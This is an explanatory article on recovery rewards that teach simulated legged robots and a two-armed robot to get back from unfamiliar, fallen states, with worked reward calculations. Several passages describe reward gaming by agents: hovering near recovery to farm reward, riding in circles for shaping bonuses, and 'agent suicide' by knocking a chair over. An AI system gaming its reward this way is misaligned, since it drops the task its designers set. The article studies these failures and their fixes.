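# Recovery rewards: teaching reinforcement learning agents to return from unfamiliar states

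## Why trained agents fail in states they have never visited

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Roboticists use this method to teach legged robots to walk, mostly in simulation. But an agent learns only from the situations it meets in training, and its behaviour in other situations can be nearly useless.

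Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *SeRO*, give the example of a four-legged robot that has learned to walk but has never lain on its back. After deployment, it collides with a person outside its field of view and tips over. Its controller keeps sending commands to the legs, but it never learned which commands would get the robot up. One way to teach this is a recovery reward, an extra reward that the robot receives only in unfamiliar states, for moving back towards states where it has already learned what to do.

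### States, actions and returns

*Ant*, a simulated four-legged robot in Gymnasium, a standard library of test environments, illustrates the basic terms. The state is the situation at one instant. Ant's agent observes it as 105 numbers, which cover the torso's height and orientation, the joint angles, the velocities and the contact forces. An action is a set of eight torques, one for each hinge in the legs. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action, and in modern work it is a neural network. After each action, which covers 0.05 seconds of simulated time, the agent receives a reward equal to its forward speed, plus a bonus of 1 for being "healthy" (roughly, for having its torso at a normal height), minus small penalties for large torques and hard contacts. This is the task reward, which is given for the job the agent is meant to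 learn. An episode is a run of up to 1,000 of these steps.

The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The value function V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from state s. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Published scores are usually undiscounted sums of reward over an episode, and the returns quoted below are also undiscounted.

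Kim and colleagues build their method on soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*. SAC trains two kinds of network together. The critic estimates Q(s, a). The agent stores each step in a replay pool, and for steps drawn from that pool the critic moves its estimate towards r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)], which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′ and next action a′, with an entropy bonus included. The actor is the policy π, and it learns to prefer actions for which Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) is high. The entropy bonus, −α log π, keeps the agent exploring by rewarding randomness in its choice of action, and the temperature α sets the size of the bonus. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, later made α adjust itself during training. They also train two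 critics and use the lower estimate, because value estimates tend to be too high.

The critic and the actor are both trained on starting states drawn from the replay pool, so neither is trained on a starting state the agent never visited.

### How a state comes to be unfamiliar

A state is familiar, or in-distribution, if it resembles those the agent visited in training, and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it doesn't. The network returns eight torques for any 105 numbers it receives, even when they describe an unfamiliar state. But training has never corrected the torques it returns there, so there is no reason to expect them to be good.

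Some gaps in an agent's experience are unavoidable because there are far too many possible states to cover. For walking robots, the biggest gap is deliberate, because training episodes normally end when the robot falls, and the simulator then puts it back on its feet. In Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a one-legged robot, an episode ends once the torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from upright. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes similar rules as typical of locomotion training, and mujocolab's documentation lists ready-made functions that end an episode on bad orientation or low height.

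*DeepMimic* (2018), a method for teaching simulated characters to imitate motion clips, gives two decent reasons for ending an episode when the character falls. First, the character gets no reward for the rest of the episode, so it learns to avoid falling. Second, a beginner falls constantly, so without early termination most of the early training data would show a character struggling on the ground, and much of the network's capacity would go into modelling those hopeless moments. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated rats, fruit flies and stick insects to reproduce recorded movements, also uses early termination for efficiency. But an agent trained this way never sees what happens after a fall, so it may have a million steps of experience and none on the floor.

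Changing the rule for ending episodes also changes which states become familiar to the agent. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) reserves some training environments for recovery and、 in those environments, suspends the rule that ends an episode for instability for three seconds, so that the robot has time to stand up. Early in training, an upward pull helps the robot rise, and the pull is gradually reduced to almost nothing. Xu and colleagues, who train a humanoid to fall safely and get up again, also don't end episodes at a collision.

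Once deployed, an agent encounters states that were missing from its training. Xu and colleagues say that disturbances such as a stray push, a loose stone or an unexpected gust can topple a legged robot, and that balance controllers can make falls rarer but cannot eliminate them.

Agents can fail after departures from familiar states that are much smaller than a fall. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) let one trained agent walk for a while, then gave control of the robot to a second agent that had learned the same task separately in the same environment. At the handover, the robot was upright and moving well, and the first agent could nearly always have carried on. The researchers trained ten agents per algorithm in each environment and took handover points from each agent's 100 best runs out of 200. When both agents had learned with SAC, the second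 failed after 38.0% of handovers on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, compared with a failure rate of 0.92% for the first agents on their own. The figures were 32.6% and 0.37% on Hopper, and 26.9% and 0.78% on Walker2D, another two-legged robot. On the four-legged Ant, only 2.7% of handovers failed. With PPO, another widely used algorithm, the failure rate on Humanoid was 81.6% after handovers and 3.9% for the first agents on their own.

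Some agents coped much better than these averages suggest, and others much worse (the Humanoid figure for SAC has a spread of ±33.9 points). Still, Lan and colleagues' explanation is convincing. Each agent learns to hold its upper body in its own fixed posture and to balance in its own way. When they plotted the states that six Humanoid agents visited, the six sets barely overlapped, even for agents trained with the same algorithm. An agent could therefore find even another agent's normal mid-stride posture unfamiliar.

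The critic's estimates partly predict failure. For SAC on Humanoid, the estimate averaged 590 in the agent's own states. In states inherited from other SAC agents, it averaged 305 (±182) when the agent went on to succeed and 103 (±136) when it went on to fail. These two ranges overlap considerably, so a threshold on the estimate alone would produce many false alarms and misses.

Trained agents can sometimes cope with unfamiliar states. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to teach a real four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk in about two hours, entirely on flat ground. It then walked up and down a slope, rammed through a barrier of wooden blocks and stepped down stairs with no further training. They credit SAC's entropy bonus, which makes the agent practise slightly wrong actions and so visit a wider range of states. The bonus may well have helped, although Lan and colleagues' SAC agents had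 it too and still failed often. It probably also helped that a robot on a slope is still on its feet, in a posture close to those it encountered in training. When the Minitaur fell over during training, a person had to reset it.

### Four robots, upright and overturned

Kim and colleagues test agents in fallen positions, using four simulated robots: HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional runner with a front and a back leg), Hopper, Walker2D and Ant. For each robot, they made two environments. In the first, the robot starts upright and the episode ends when it flips over (HalfCheetah and Ant) or falls down (Hopper and Walker2D). In the second, the robot starts in a position it could never have experienced in the first. HalfCheetah and Ant start upside down, Hopper starts face up and Walker2D starts face down. All four robots are physically able to get out of these positions, which makes this test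 easier than many real accidents.

Kim and colleagues changed the standard rules for ending episodes. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the standard HalfCheetah environment never ends an episode early, so an ordinary HalfCheetah agent may well get some experience of being upside down. The modified rule prevents this. For Ant, Kim and colleagues end the episode based on the torso's pitch or roll, while the standard rule uses its height.

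The agents trained with SAC for 1 million steps in the upright environments, then ran in both without further learning. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes on five random seeds, meaning five training runs with different random starting conditions.

| Robot | Fallen starting position | Return from upright start | Return from fallen start |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Upside down | 11,896 ± 592 | −635 ± 112 |
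| Hopper | Face up | 3,411 ± 147 | 758 ± 366 |
| Walker2D | Face down | 4,070 ± 433 | 576 ± 528 |
| Ant | Upside down | 5,555 ± 866 | 0.86 ± 8.49 |

Scores drop enormously for every robot, but the last column should be read with care because the task rewards moving forward, not getting up. HalfCheetah's reward, for example, is forward speed minus a torque penalty, which under the standard settings can't exceed 0.6 per step, or 600 over a full episode. If Kim and colleagues kept those settings, the penalty alone can't explain the average score of −635, so the overturned robot must on balance have slid backwards.

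Hopper's score of 758 may not indicate even partial success. According to Gymnasium's version history, the Hopper environment before version 5 gave a health bonus of 1 on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. Kim and colleagues modified version 2. If they kept the bonus unchanged, a Hopper lying motionless for 1,000 steps would score close to 1,000.

The result is to some extent built in, because the experiment removes fallen states from training and then tests the agent on them. But ending episodes at a fall is ordinary practice, and vigorous leg movements could conceivably have flipped the robot over by accident and let it run on. The returns make it unlikely that this happened often.

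### Preventing the fall, practising for it, recovering from it

Prevention aims to keep the agent out of unfamiliar states. In one family of methods, the agent learns a model that predicts the results of its actions, estimates how uncertain the model is about each course of action, and avoids those with high uncertainty. These methods use epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data of a given kind, rather than uncertainty from randomness in the world, which more data doesn't remove. Prevention spares the robot the damage of a fall, but it doesn't help the robot get up once it has fallen.

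Training a robot on troublesome states before it is deployed makes those states familiar. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to walk, get up from arbitrary fallen postures and then resume the commanded motion, and they ran it on a full-size humanoid weighing 64.5 kg. In simulation, the robot got up in 96.80% of trials. So the problem in the table above has a good solution for falls, where engineers know exactly what to expect. However, the researchers had to foresee the falls and know what a good recovery looks like. They gave the robot recorded examples of getting up and a separate set of rewards for when it isn't upright, including one for raising its torso to a set height.

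Recovery in the narrower sense deals with departures that nobody prepared for. Kim and colleagues use two phases: a training phase, in which the agent learns the task, and a retraining phase, which begins after the trained agent has ended up in an unfamiliar state. In the retraining phase, the agent practises returning to familiar states and then doing the original task again. The first time a robot falls, it therefore needs a second round of trial and error before it can get up. Kim and colleagues present recovery as a complement to prevention, which seems right, since even a cautious robot will sometimes fall.

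During retraining, the task reward gives little guidance to a robot on its back. A recovery reward provides that guidance as an auxiliary reward, which is an extra reward for behaviour that the task reward doesn't directly encourage. Kim and colleagues compute theirs from the network's own uncertainty, so nobody has to define what getting up means for each robot and each accident.

Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one because both depend on the same weights. For example, a robot could lose the ability to walk while learning to roll over and stand up.

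## How the recovery reward is combined with the task reward

A fallen robot has to get back to familiar states and then resume its task, and it's hard to write a single reward that teaches both. Researchers mostly use two rewards and switch between them according to the robot's state. They also penalise the robot for departing from its old behaviour, which limits catastrophic forgetting.

### The switched reward

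In SeRO, Kim and colleagues define the reward during retraining as

r = r_task if the state s is familiar, and r = λ · r_rec(s′) if s is unfamiliar.

Here r_task is the task reward, r_rec is the recovery reward, s′ is the state that follows the action, and λ is a constant that sets the size of the recovery reward relative to the task reward. SeRO's recovery reward is −d(s′), where d is the uncertainty distance. This score is based on the network's own uncertainty and runs from 0 near the training states to 1 far from them. The recovery reward is therefore close to −1 when the robot is in a very unfamiliar state and rises towards 0 as the robot approaches familiar ones.

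*LaMOuR* (Kim, Seo and Kim, 2025) keeps the switch but replaces both of its parts. A language model writes the code for the recovery reward and for a check that returns 1 if the robot could do its original task from the current state and 0 if it couldn't. *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recovery via Auxiliary Reward* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents SRL-AR, whose recovery reward is the agent's distance from low-return experience divided by its distance from high-return experience. This reward is positive and grows as the agent gets closer to states where it used to do well.

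SeRO needs a way to decide which states count as familiar. Its main experiments used the environment's rules, under which any state that could occur in the upright training environment was familiar. A robot in the field has no such rules, so Kim and colleagues repeated the retraining with a threshold, counting a state as familiar whenever its uncertainty distance was below a set value. On all four robots, the learning curves were about the same as with the environment's rules.

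### One retraining step

Before retraining, the agent copies its policy. One copy, the original policy, stays fixed while the other continues to learn. Suppose Ant is on its back, λ is 1, and the uncertainty distance is 0.8 now and 0.6 a moment later (invented values). One step of SeRO then runs as follows.

1. The agent observes Ant's state. The frozen original network gives this state an uncertainty distance of 0.8.
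2. The learning policy turns the same observation into a probability distribution over actions and draws eight torques from it.
3. The simulator applies the torques and returns the next state, which has a distance of 0.6, along with the usual task reward.
4. Because the robot started the step in an unfamiliar state, the agent ignores the task reward and records −0.6 instead.
5. The old state, the action, the reward of −0.6, the new state and the old distance of 0.8 all go into the replay pool.
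6. The agent draws a batch of stored steps. For this one, the critic moves its estimate towards −0.6 plus 0.99 times its estimate for the next state and action, including the entropy bonus. If that estimate is 50, the target is 48.9.
7. The actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. A penalty for departing from the original policy also applies, but with a weight of only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, because the robot is far from familiar states.

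LaMOuR's procedure is almost the same, but it uses the language model's check instead of the distance. It also starts with a new critic and an empty replay pool, and it does its updates together after each episode.

Using the frozen network to compute the distance in step 1 matters because, with the learning network, the floor would become more familiar the longer the robot lay on it. The robot's score would then improve while it lay still.

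### Why the task reward doesn't get the robot up

The simplest alternative is to give the task reward in every state and let the robot learn how to recover on its own. Kim and colleagues tested this as a baseline called SAC-env, and it failed on all four robots. One of them, Ant, learned to move along on its back.

Even under the task reward, turning over is a much better policy for an overturned Ant than scrabbling along. An upright Ant earned about 5.6 per step. Suppose that an overturned one can earn 0.5 per step by scrabbling (an invented figure). At a discount factor of 0.99, scrabbling forever is worth 0.5/0.01 = 50. If Ant instead spent 100 steps turning over, earning nothing, and then earned 5 per step, the same starting position would be worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 500, or about 183. Turning over is hard to learn because a slightly better leg movement makes the robot scrabble faster straight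 away, whereas half a roll earns nothing and probably loses some speed. Kim and colleagues describe the result as a local optimum, a behaviour that every small change makes worse even though a very different behaviour would be far better.

The other baseline, SAC-zero, removes this incentive by giving zero reward in every unfamiliar state and the task reward in familiar ones, so the robot can earn reward only by getting up. But until it gets up once, the critic has no reward to pass back from one state to the one before it. It therefore has no basis for valuing one state on the floor above another, and only the entropy bonus shapes the policy. After the first success, a state 20 steps from recovery is worth about 82% as much as a recovered one.

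Whether SAC-zero works therefore depends on how likely the robot is to recover by accident. On HalfCheetah, it never returned to familiar states. SeRO's agents did so on every random seed, by shaking their legs to start a rotation, hitting the floor and tumbling over, a sequence that random movement is unlikely to produce. On the other three robots, SAC-zero learned more slowly than SeRO and didn't regain its original performance. In LaMOuR, Kim and colleagues reran both methods as baselines and found the same pattern on these four robots. Both failed on two harder problems, a humanoid lying on the floor and a two-armed robot that has to pick up a fallen chair.

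The same thing happened in a small navigation test in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026). An agent that had learned a route to a goal was placed at a misleading starting point and rewarded only for the outcome. It explored blindly until it recovered by accident, so improvement came late. The proposed remedy keeps the reward unchanged, but whenever a run happens to rejoin the states that the old policy used to visit, it saves that stretch of the run and trains the agent to imitate it. The agent learns more from each accidental recovery this way, but the method can't help until one occurs.

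SeRO adds both the recovery reward and the penalty for forgetting to SAC-zero, so the main comparison can't separate their effects on final performance. HalfCheetah's first return, however, is almost certainly due to the recovery reward, because the penalty has little weight while the robot is upside down and in any case pulls it towards a policy that never learned to turn over.

### When staying away pays better

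A reward that varies between unfamiliar states gives the robot a direction to follow, but it also lets the robot earn reward without doing the task. An illustrative calculation, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows when this becomes a problem.

Take a discount factor of 0.99 and a task that pays 5 per step. Doing the task forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. Now suppose that the recovery reward is +1 per step, multiplied by λ. Staying in unfamiliar states forever is worth 100λ. If the robot instead returns after k steps, its total is

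(1 − 0.99ᵏ) × 100λ + 0.99ᵏ × 500,

which is a weighted average of the two values. Returning is therefore better if λ is below 5, and lingering is better if λ is above 5, however long the journey back takes. With λ = 6, a robot that knows perfectly well how to stand up would do better to stay on the floor. It would even do better to lie down again after standing up.

In practice, recovery rewards usually increase as the robot gets closer to recovery, which makes the problem worse. If the reward reaches 3 just before the robot counts as upright, the limit on λ falls from 5 to about 1.7. Above that limit, the robot gets the most reward by getting almost all the way up and stopping there.

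SRL-AR's ratio could cause this because it is always positive and has no upper limit near the high-return states. If the agent stops receiving the ratio when it reaches familiar states, it has a reason to hover outside them. But Xie and colleagues report returns after retraining close to those from the training phase, so their agents evidently didn't hover for long. They multiply the ratio by a constant, and a small enough constant would keep the incentive weak.

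SeRO avoids the problem by making its recovery reward negative. With λ = 1, a robot that stays at a distance of 0.8 forever collects −80. If it gets up over 50 steps at an average distance of 0.5 and then earns 5 per step, it collects about 283. Any positive task reward is better than lingering, whatever the value of λ.

That protection disappears if the task reward is negative. Engineers often give an agent a small penalty for each step so that it will hurry. If the penalty is 1 per step and the task goes on indefinitely, being in familiar states is worth −100. Staying at a distance of 0.5 is worth −50, so with a mildly negative recovery reward the agent does better by not returning. Returning may well be worthwhile if the task ends soon, since the penalties total only about 18 if the robot can finish within 20 steps of getting back. Small values of λ are risky here because they shrink the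 penalty for staying in unfamiliar states. In LaMOuR's experiments λ was 0.05 for the humanoid and 0.01 for the chair task. At a scale of 0.05, a SeRO-style penalty could never total more than 5, compared with 100 for the task. With a positive task reward, the same small values are helpful because they keep a positive recovery reward small relative to the task reward.

Kim and colleagues found a related problem in PushChair, a simulated task in which a two-armed robot pushes a chair to a target. The original task reward was negative to encourage quick success. For their experiment, the researchers ended the episode whenever the chair tilted more than 36 degrees. The agent could then stop accumulating negative reward by knocking the chair over, which scored better than pushing it to the target, a behavior they call "agent suicide".

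The discount factor in PushChair was 0.95, so a cost of 1 per step forever (again an invented figure) adds up to −20. Tipping the chair over after ten steps limits the total to about −8. Kim and colleagues made the reward for each stage of the task positive and added a large penalty for tipping the chair. They acknowledge that the new reward no longer encourages speed. The original task reward caused this failure, not the recovery reward. But an engineer who adds a recovery reward to an existing task also keeps the incentives of the task reward, and a negative task reward that works well when every episode ends in success or failure can work badly once the agent has another option.

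### Paying for progress

Reinforcement learning researchers knew that extra rewards could cause unwanted behaviour long before anyone applied them to recovery. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle that moves along a row of positions. Each move has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal at the end of the row has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns -1, so the bicycle gains 1 from every round trip and can go back and forth forever. Klassen also cites a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

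Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that can't cause this. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and adds to the task reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For recovery, a natural potential is the negative of the distance from familiar states. With γ = 0.99, a move from a distance of 0.8 to 0.6 earns 0.99 × (−0.6) + 0.8 = 0.206. The move back earns 0.99 × (−0.8) + 0.6 = −0.192, which cancels nearly all of the gain. The agent has no incentive to move back and forth for the small remainder, because waiting at 0.8 for the same two steps earns exactly as much after discounting.

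The same cancellation happens over any sequence of moves. When the agent adds up the discounted values of F, the potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only −Φ of the first state remains, if the episode is long enough for discounting to make the last term negligible. A robot that starts at a distance of 0.8 therefore collects 0.8 in total whether it gets up, rolls around or lies still, so the bonus can't change which behaviour is best.

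Klassen's slides give the proof in terms of Q-values. If Q*(s, a) is the best achievable return after action a in state s, it satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets it equal to the expected reward plus γ times the best Q* in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the problem with the extra reward, whose solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a given state change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The same identity holds for the value of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy under the extra reward is also nearly optimal for the original task. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any extra reward other than a potential difference may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

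The extra reward F can speed up learning even though it doesn't change what is best. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that, for agents that store their Q-values in a table, adding F to the reward has the same effect on learning as raising each starting Q-value by Φ(s). The potential Φ is therefore a first guess at how good each state is. A good guess saves time, but Wiewiora notes that starting values that are too low can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

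According to Klassen, the ideal potential would be the optimal value function. A distance between 0 and 1 is very small compared with a task worth 500, so a useful recovery potential would probably need a multiplier in the hundreds. With a multiplier of 500, moving from a distance of 0.8 to 0.6 would earn a reward of 103. The multiplier can't change the optimal policy, which is an advantage over λ in the switched reward.

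The switched reward has no such guarantee, for two reasons. First, it removes the task reward in unfamiliar states, whereas Ng, Harada and Russell's result covers rewards added to the task reward. Second, SeRO's −d(s′) is direct shaping. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes direct shaping, which rewards the current value of Φ, from potential-based shaping, which rewards an improvement in Φ. Suppose a robot's quickest route to a target crosses unfamiliar states. That route is best under the task reward, but a detour may be best under the switched reward.

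Keeping the task reward on and adding a potential-based term would restore the guarantee, but the robot might not learn to get up. The guarantee covers which policy is best, and SAC-env failed to find the right policy even though its reward already made that policy the best one. An overturned Ant would still earn reward for scrabbling. A large enough potential might well outweigh that by rewarding every few degrees of roll, but this is a guess, because SeRO's and LaMOuR's main comparisons don't include such an agent.

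*ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses potentials for recovery. A large pretrained policy takes camera images and a written instruction and controls a robot arm that handles objects. When something goes wrong, a second, smaller policy supplies corrections. Its reward adds up the changes in several potentials, each written φ(s′) − φ(s), and subtracts small amounts for large or jerky corrections. One potential measures how far an object has travelled towards its target. It is 0 when recovery starts and 1 on arrival, so carrying the object from a quarter of the way to halfway earns 0.25.

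Their formula leaves out the γ in front of φ(s′) because they have no separate task reward during this training. With the exact formula, every behaviour would collect almost the same total over a long episode, so the agent would have nothing to learn from. The plain difference, discounted over time, makes early progress worth more than late progress.

Hu and colleagues also put a gate on each term. For example, the reward for moving an object towards its target stays off until the robot has grasped the object. The robot succeeded in 66.7% of simulated trials with the gates, 48.3% when all the terms relevant to the failure were on from the start, and 36.7% with no recovery training. Each figure comes from 60 trials across three tasks. The gap between 66.7% and 48.3% is about twice its standard error, so the gates probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

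Gates weaken the protection against going in circles. In principle, a robot could carry an object halfway to its target, let go, nudge it back while the gate is closed, and collect the same reward again. The higher success rate suggests that this rarely or never happened.

### Holding on to the original skill

Policy consolidation, the penalty for departing from the original policy, adds this term to the actor's objective:

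w(s) · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_org(·|s)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the learning policy π differs from the original policy π_org in state s, and it is zero when the two are identical. Suppose each policy draws a torque from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the centres of the curves are 0.2 apart. The divergence is then 0.2²/(2 × 0.1²) = 2. The weight w(s) determines how much of this divergence counts as a penalty, and the three methods set it differently. The table shows the weight for an upright robot with an uncertainty distance of 0.1 and an overturned one with a distance of 0.8 (again invented values).

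| Method | Weight w(s) | Upright robot | Overturned robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeRO | 1 − uncertainty distance | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| LaMOuR | Result of the language model's check | 1 | 0 |
| SRL-AR | Constant β | β | β |

In SeRO and LaMOuR, the penalty has no other multiplier, so one unit of divergence offsets one unit of expected return. For the upright robot in the example, SeRO's penalty is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, less than the reward for one step of a task that gives 5 per step. The penalty has a mild effect once the critic works well, but it probably matters more before LaMOuR's new critic has learned to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

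The case for a low weight in unfamiliar states is that the original policy was never trained to get up, so its actions there are not a useful guide. Kim and colleagues argue that pulling the agent towards those actions may hinder recovery. The pull is strongest when the original policy has a small standard deviation around a wrong action. If the standard deviations in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the same difference in torque would give a divergence of 8.

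The best evidence for this comes from work on a different problem. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, gave a simulated robot arm four jobs in sequence: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall. The arm could already do the last two but had to learn the first two to reach them. A fallen robot is in a similar position, since it has to learn to stand before it can use its ability to walk.

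With ordinary SAC, the arm forgot the two old skills while learning the new ones and did no better than an arm trained from scratch. Wołczyk and colleagues then tried several ways of preserving the old skills, including a KL penalty applied with equal weight to every state the arm was currently visiting. They report that this penalty "fails completely" because it also makes the arm imitate the old policy on jobs that policy never learned. When they applied the penalty only to stored states from the original training, the arm completed all four jobs 80% of the time.

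The unweighted penalty can work well. In NetHack, a dungeon game, it was the best method tried and helped double the previous record for neural networks, from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. The agent had started as an imitation of an expert program and already played reasonably well in the states it was visiting. SeRO and LaMOuR weight the penalty because it helps where the old policy is competent but does harm elsewhere.

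By that reasoning, SRL-AR's constant weight should slow recovery, but Xie and colleagues found that the penalty helped overall, since returns were lower on all four robots without it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the reasoning. A small β might be too weak to stop the robot from getting up, and once the robot can get up, it spends most of its time in familiar states, where imitation is useful.

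A weakness of SeRO and LaMOuR is that one signal controls both the reward and the penalty. If LaMOuR's check wrongly passes a robot that is still on its back, the agent receives the task reward, as in SAC-env, and is penalized for every departure from a policy that can't get the robot up. An uncertainty distance that is too low causes a similar problem in SeRO.

The experiment with the robot arm also shows a weakness in both methods. Their penalty applies to states in the replay pool, but LaMOuR's pool starts empty and contains only states from the floor until the robot first gets up. The penalty's weight is zero in those states, so nothing protects the ability to walk while the network learns a new skill. The agent probably loses some of its old skill and, once upright, quickly relearns it by imitating the frozen copy. That would fit how quickly SeRO's agents regained their original returns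 after learning to recover. Storing familiar states from the training phase and including them in every update, as Wołczyk and colleagues did, would fix this but use some extra memory.

Hu and colleagues avoid forgetting by never changing the original policy. The robot's action is the original policy's action plus a correction from the smaller policy. A switch sets the correction to zero unless a vision-language model, which interprets camera images, detects a kind of failure that the robot has trained for, so in normal operation the robot behaves exactly as it did before. The method requires a separate correction policy for each kind of failure and a detector that can recognise them. When the detector reports a failure that isn't in its catalogue, the original policy continues without correction.

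## Using the network's own uncertainty as a distance

SeRO's recovery reward and its penalty for forgetting both depend on the uncertainty distance, which we assumed was known in the worked examples above. Kim and colleagues consider a robot's true distance from its training states infeasible to calculate. Instead, they switch off random parts of the policy network and measure how much its response to the same state varies.

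### From dropout to a distance

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a neural network each time the network processes an input. Engineers normally use it only during training, to stop the network from relying too heavily on a few units. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that it can also estimate uncertainty after training. The network processes the same input many times, with different units off each time, and a wide spread in the outputs indicates high uncertainty. This technique, Monte Carlo dropout, approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value.

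The outputs should agree fairly well in familiar states, because training has corrected them under many different patterns of missing units. Training has not brought them into agreement in unfamiliar states.

SeRO applies Monte Carlo dropout to the encoder, the part of the policy network that turns the state into a list of numbers. Two other parts turn those numbers into the mean and spread of the action distribution. The calculation for a state s has four steps.

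1. The frozen original encoder processes s a total of N times with dropout on. If eᵢⁿ is the i-th output on pass n and ēᵢ is the mean of that output over all passes, its variance is σᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ (eᵢⁿ − ēᵢ)².
2. Each variance is divided by the largest variance recorded for that output: uᵢ = σᵢ / σᵢ,max.
3. The distance is an average in which each value's weight is proportional to the value itself: d(s) = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ, with wᵢ = uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ.
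4. An agent that moves from an unfamiliar state to s′ receives the recovery reward −d(s′), multiplied by λ.

Suppose four passes give 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 for one output. The mean is 1.0 and the variance is 0.02. If the largest variance recorded for this output is 0.1, the normalised uncertainty is 0.2.

The weighted average in step 3 stops outputs with low uncertainty from hiding one with high uncertainty. With two outputs at 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are also 0.9 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A plain mean would give 0.5.

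This protection is weaker when there are many outputs. With one output at 0.9 and 255 at 0.1, the distance is only 0.13, barely above the plain mean of 0.10. The distance can also fall when the network becomes more uncertain. If the lower value in the two-output example rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the distance falls from 0.82 to 0.75. This happens whenever the rising value is less than half the current distance. It probably matters little when most outputs become more or less uncertain together, but the agent could in principle earn reward by making the network slightly more uncertain.

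### The scale and the frozen network

During training, the agent keeps a running maximum of the variance for each output. The scale starts at zero because a variance can't be negative. A distance of 1 means that the network is as uncertain as it has ever been, and that maximum may date from early in training, when the network had learned very little.

An overturned robot could easily produce variances above the recorded maximums. Kim and colleagues state that every normalised value lies between 0 and 1, so the method must either raise the maximum during retraining or cap the values at 1. Otherwise, a variance three times the recorded maximum on every output would give a distance of 3. The weight on policy consolidation, 1 − d, would then be −2, and the agent would gain from departing from the original policy.

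Capping the score at 1 would solve that problem, but every state beyond the cap would then score the same. If lying flat and being a quarter of the way up were both beyond it, the robot would get the same reward for each. Raising the maximum would preserve the difference, but it would change the scale during retraining. If a new state doubled the maximum for every output, a state that used to score 1 would score 0.5, while the replay pool would still contain rewards on the old scale. This would do little harm if the robot met its most unfamiliar states early on.

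Freezing the encoder stops a robot from improving its score by lying still. It also keeps the reward for each state roughly constant, apart from random variation in dropout and any change of scale, which helps because SAC learns repeatedly from old steps in its replay pool. The distance indicates whether a state was familiar to the original policy, so the floor still counts as unfamiliar after the robot has practised getting up thousands of times, however well the current policy copes with it.

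### What the retrained robots learned

Kim and colleagues retrained all four robots from their fallen positions, with five random seeds for each robot. They tested the agents for five episodes every 5,000 training steps. They counted task reward only in familiar states, so a robot that moved along on its back scored nothing.

SeRO's agents returned to about their original performance on all four robots. HalfCheetah is the most informative case because it never recovered with SAC-zero, the baseline that gives no reward for partial progress.

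The robots got up in various ways that the researchers had not specified. Some HalfCheetah agents tumbled forwards and others backwards. Hopper bent its upper part to raise its body, then pushed off the floor with the same part. Walker2D raised its upper body, put one knee on the floor and pushed itself up with it. Ant struck the floor with its legs and used the momentum to turn over.

LaMOuR, which shares three of SeRO's five authors, ran SeRO again on the same robots, and the agents again learned to recover. The result seems solid for these robots, although each one started from a single kind of fallen position. It is also indirect evidence that the uncertainty distance works as intended, since the agents could hardly have learned so quickly if the reward had usually pointed in the wrong direction.

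### Detecting unfamiliar states with a threshold

In the version that replaces the simulator's rules with a threshold, SeRO+OC (for "own criterion"), the reward is

r = r_task if d(s) < ε, and r = −λ · d(s′) otherwise.

SeRO+OC and the main version started from the same trained agents, and the researchers scored both by the simulator's rules. An agent that had found a way to stay on the floor with a distance below ε would have collected task reward during retraining but scored badly in the test. The learning curves were about the same with and without the threshold, so this evidently wasn't a serious problem.

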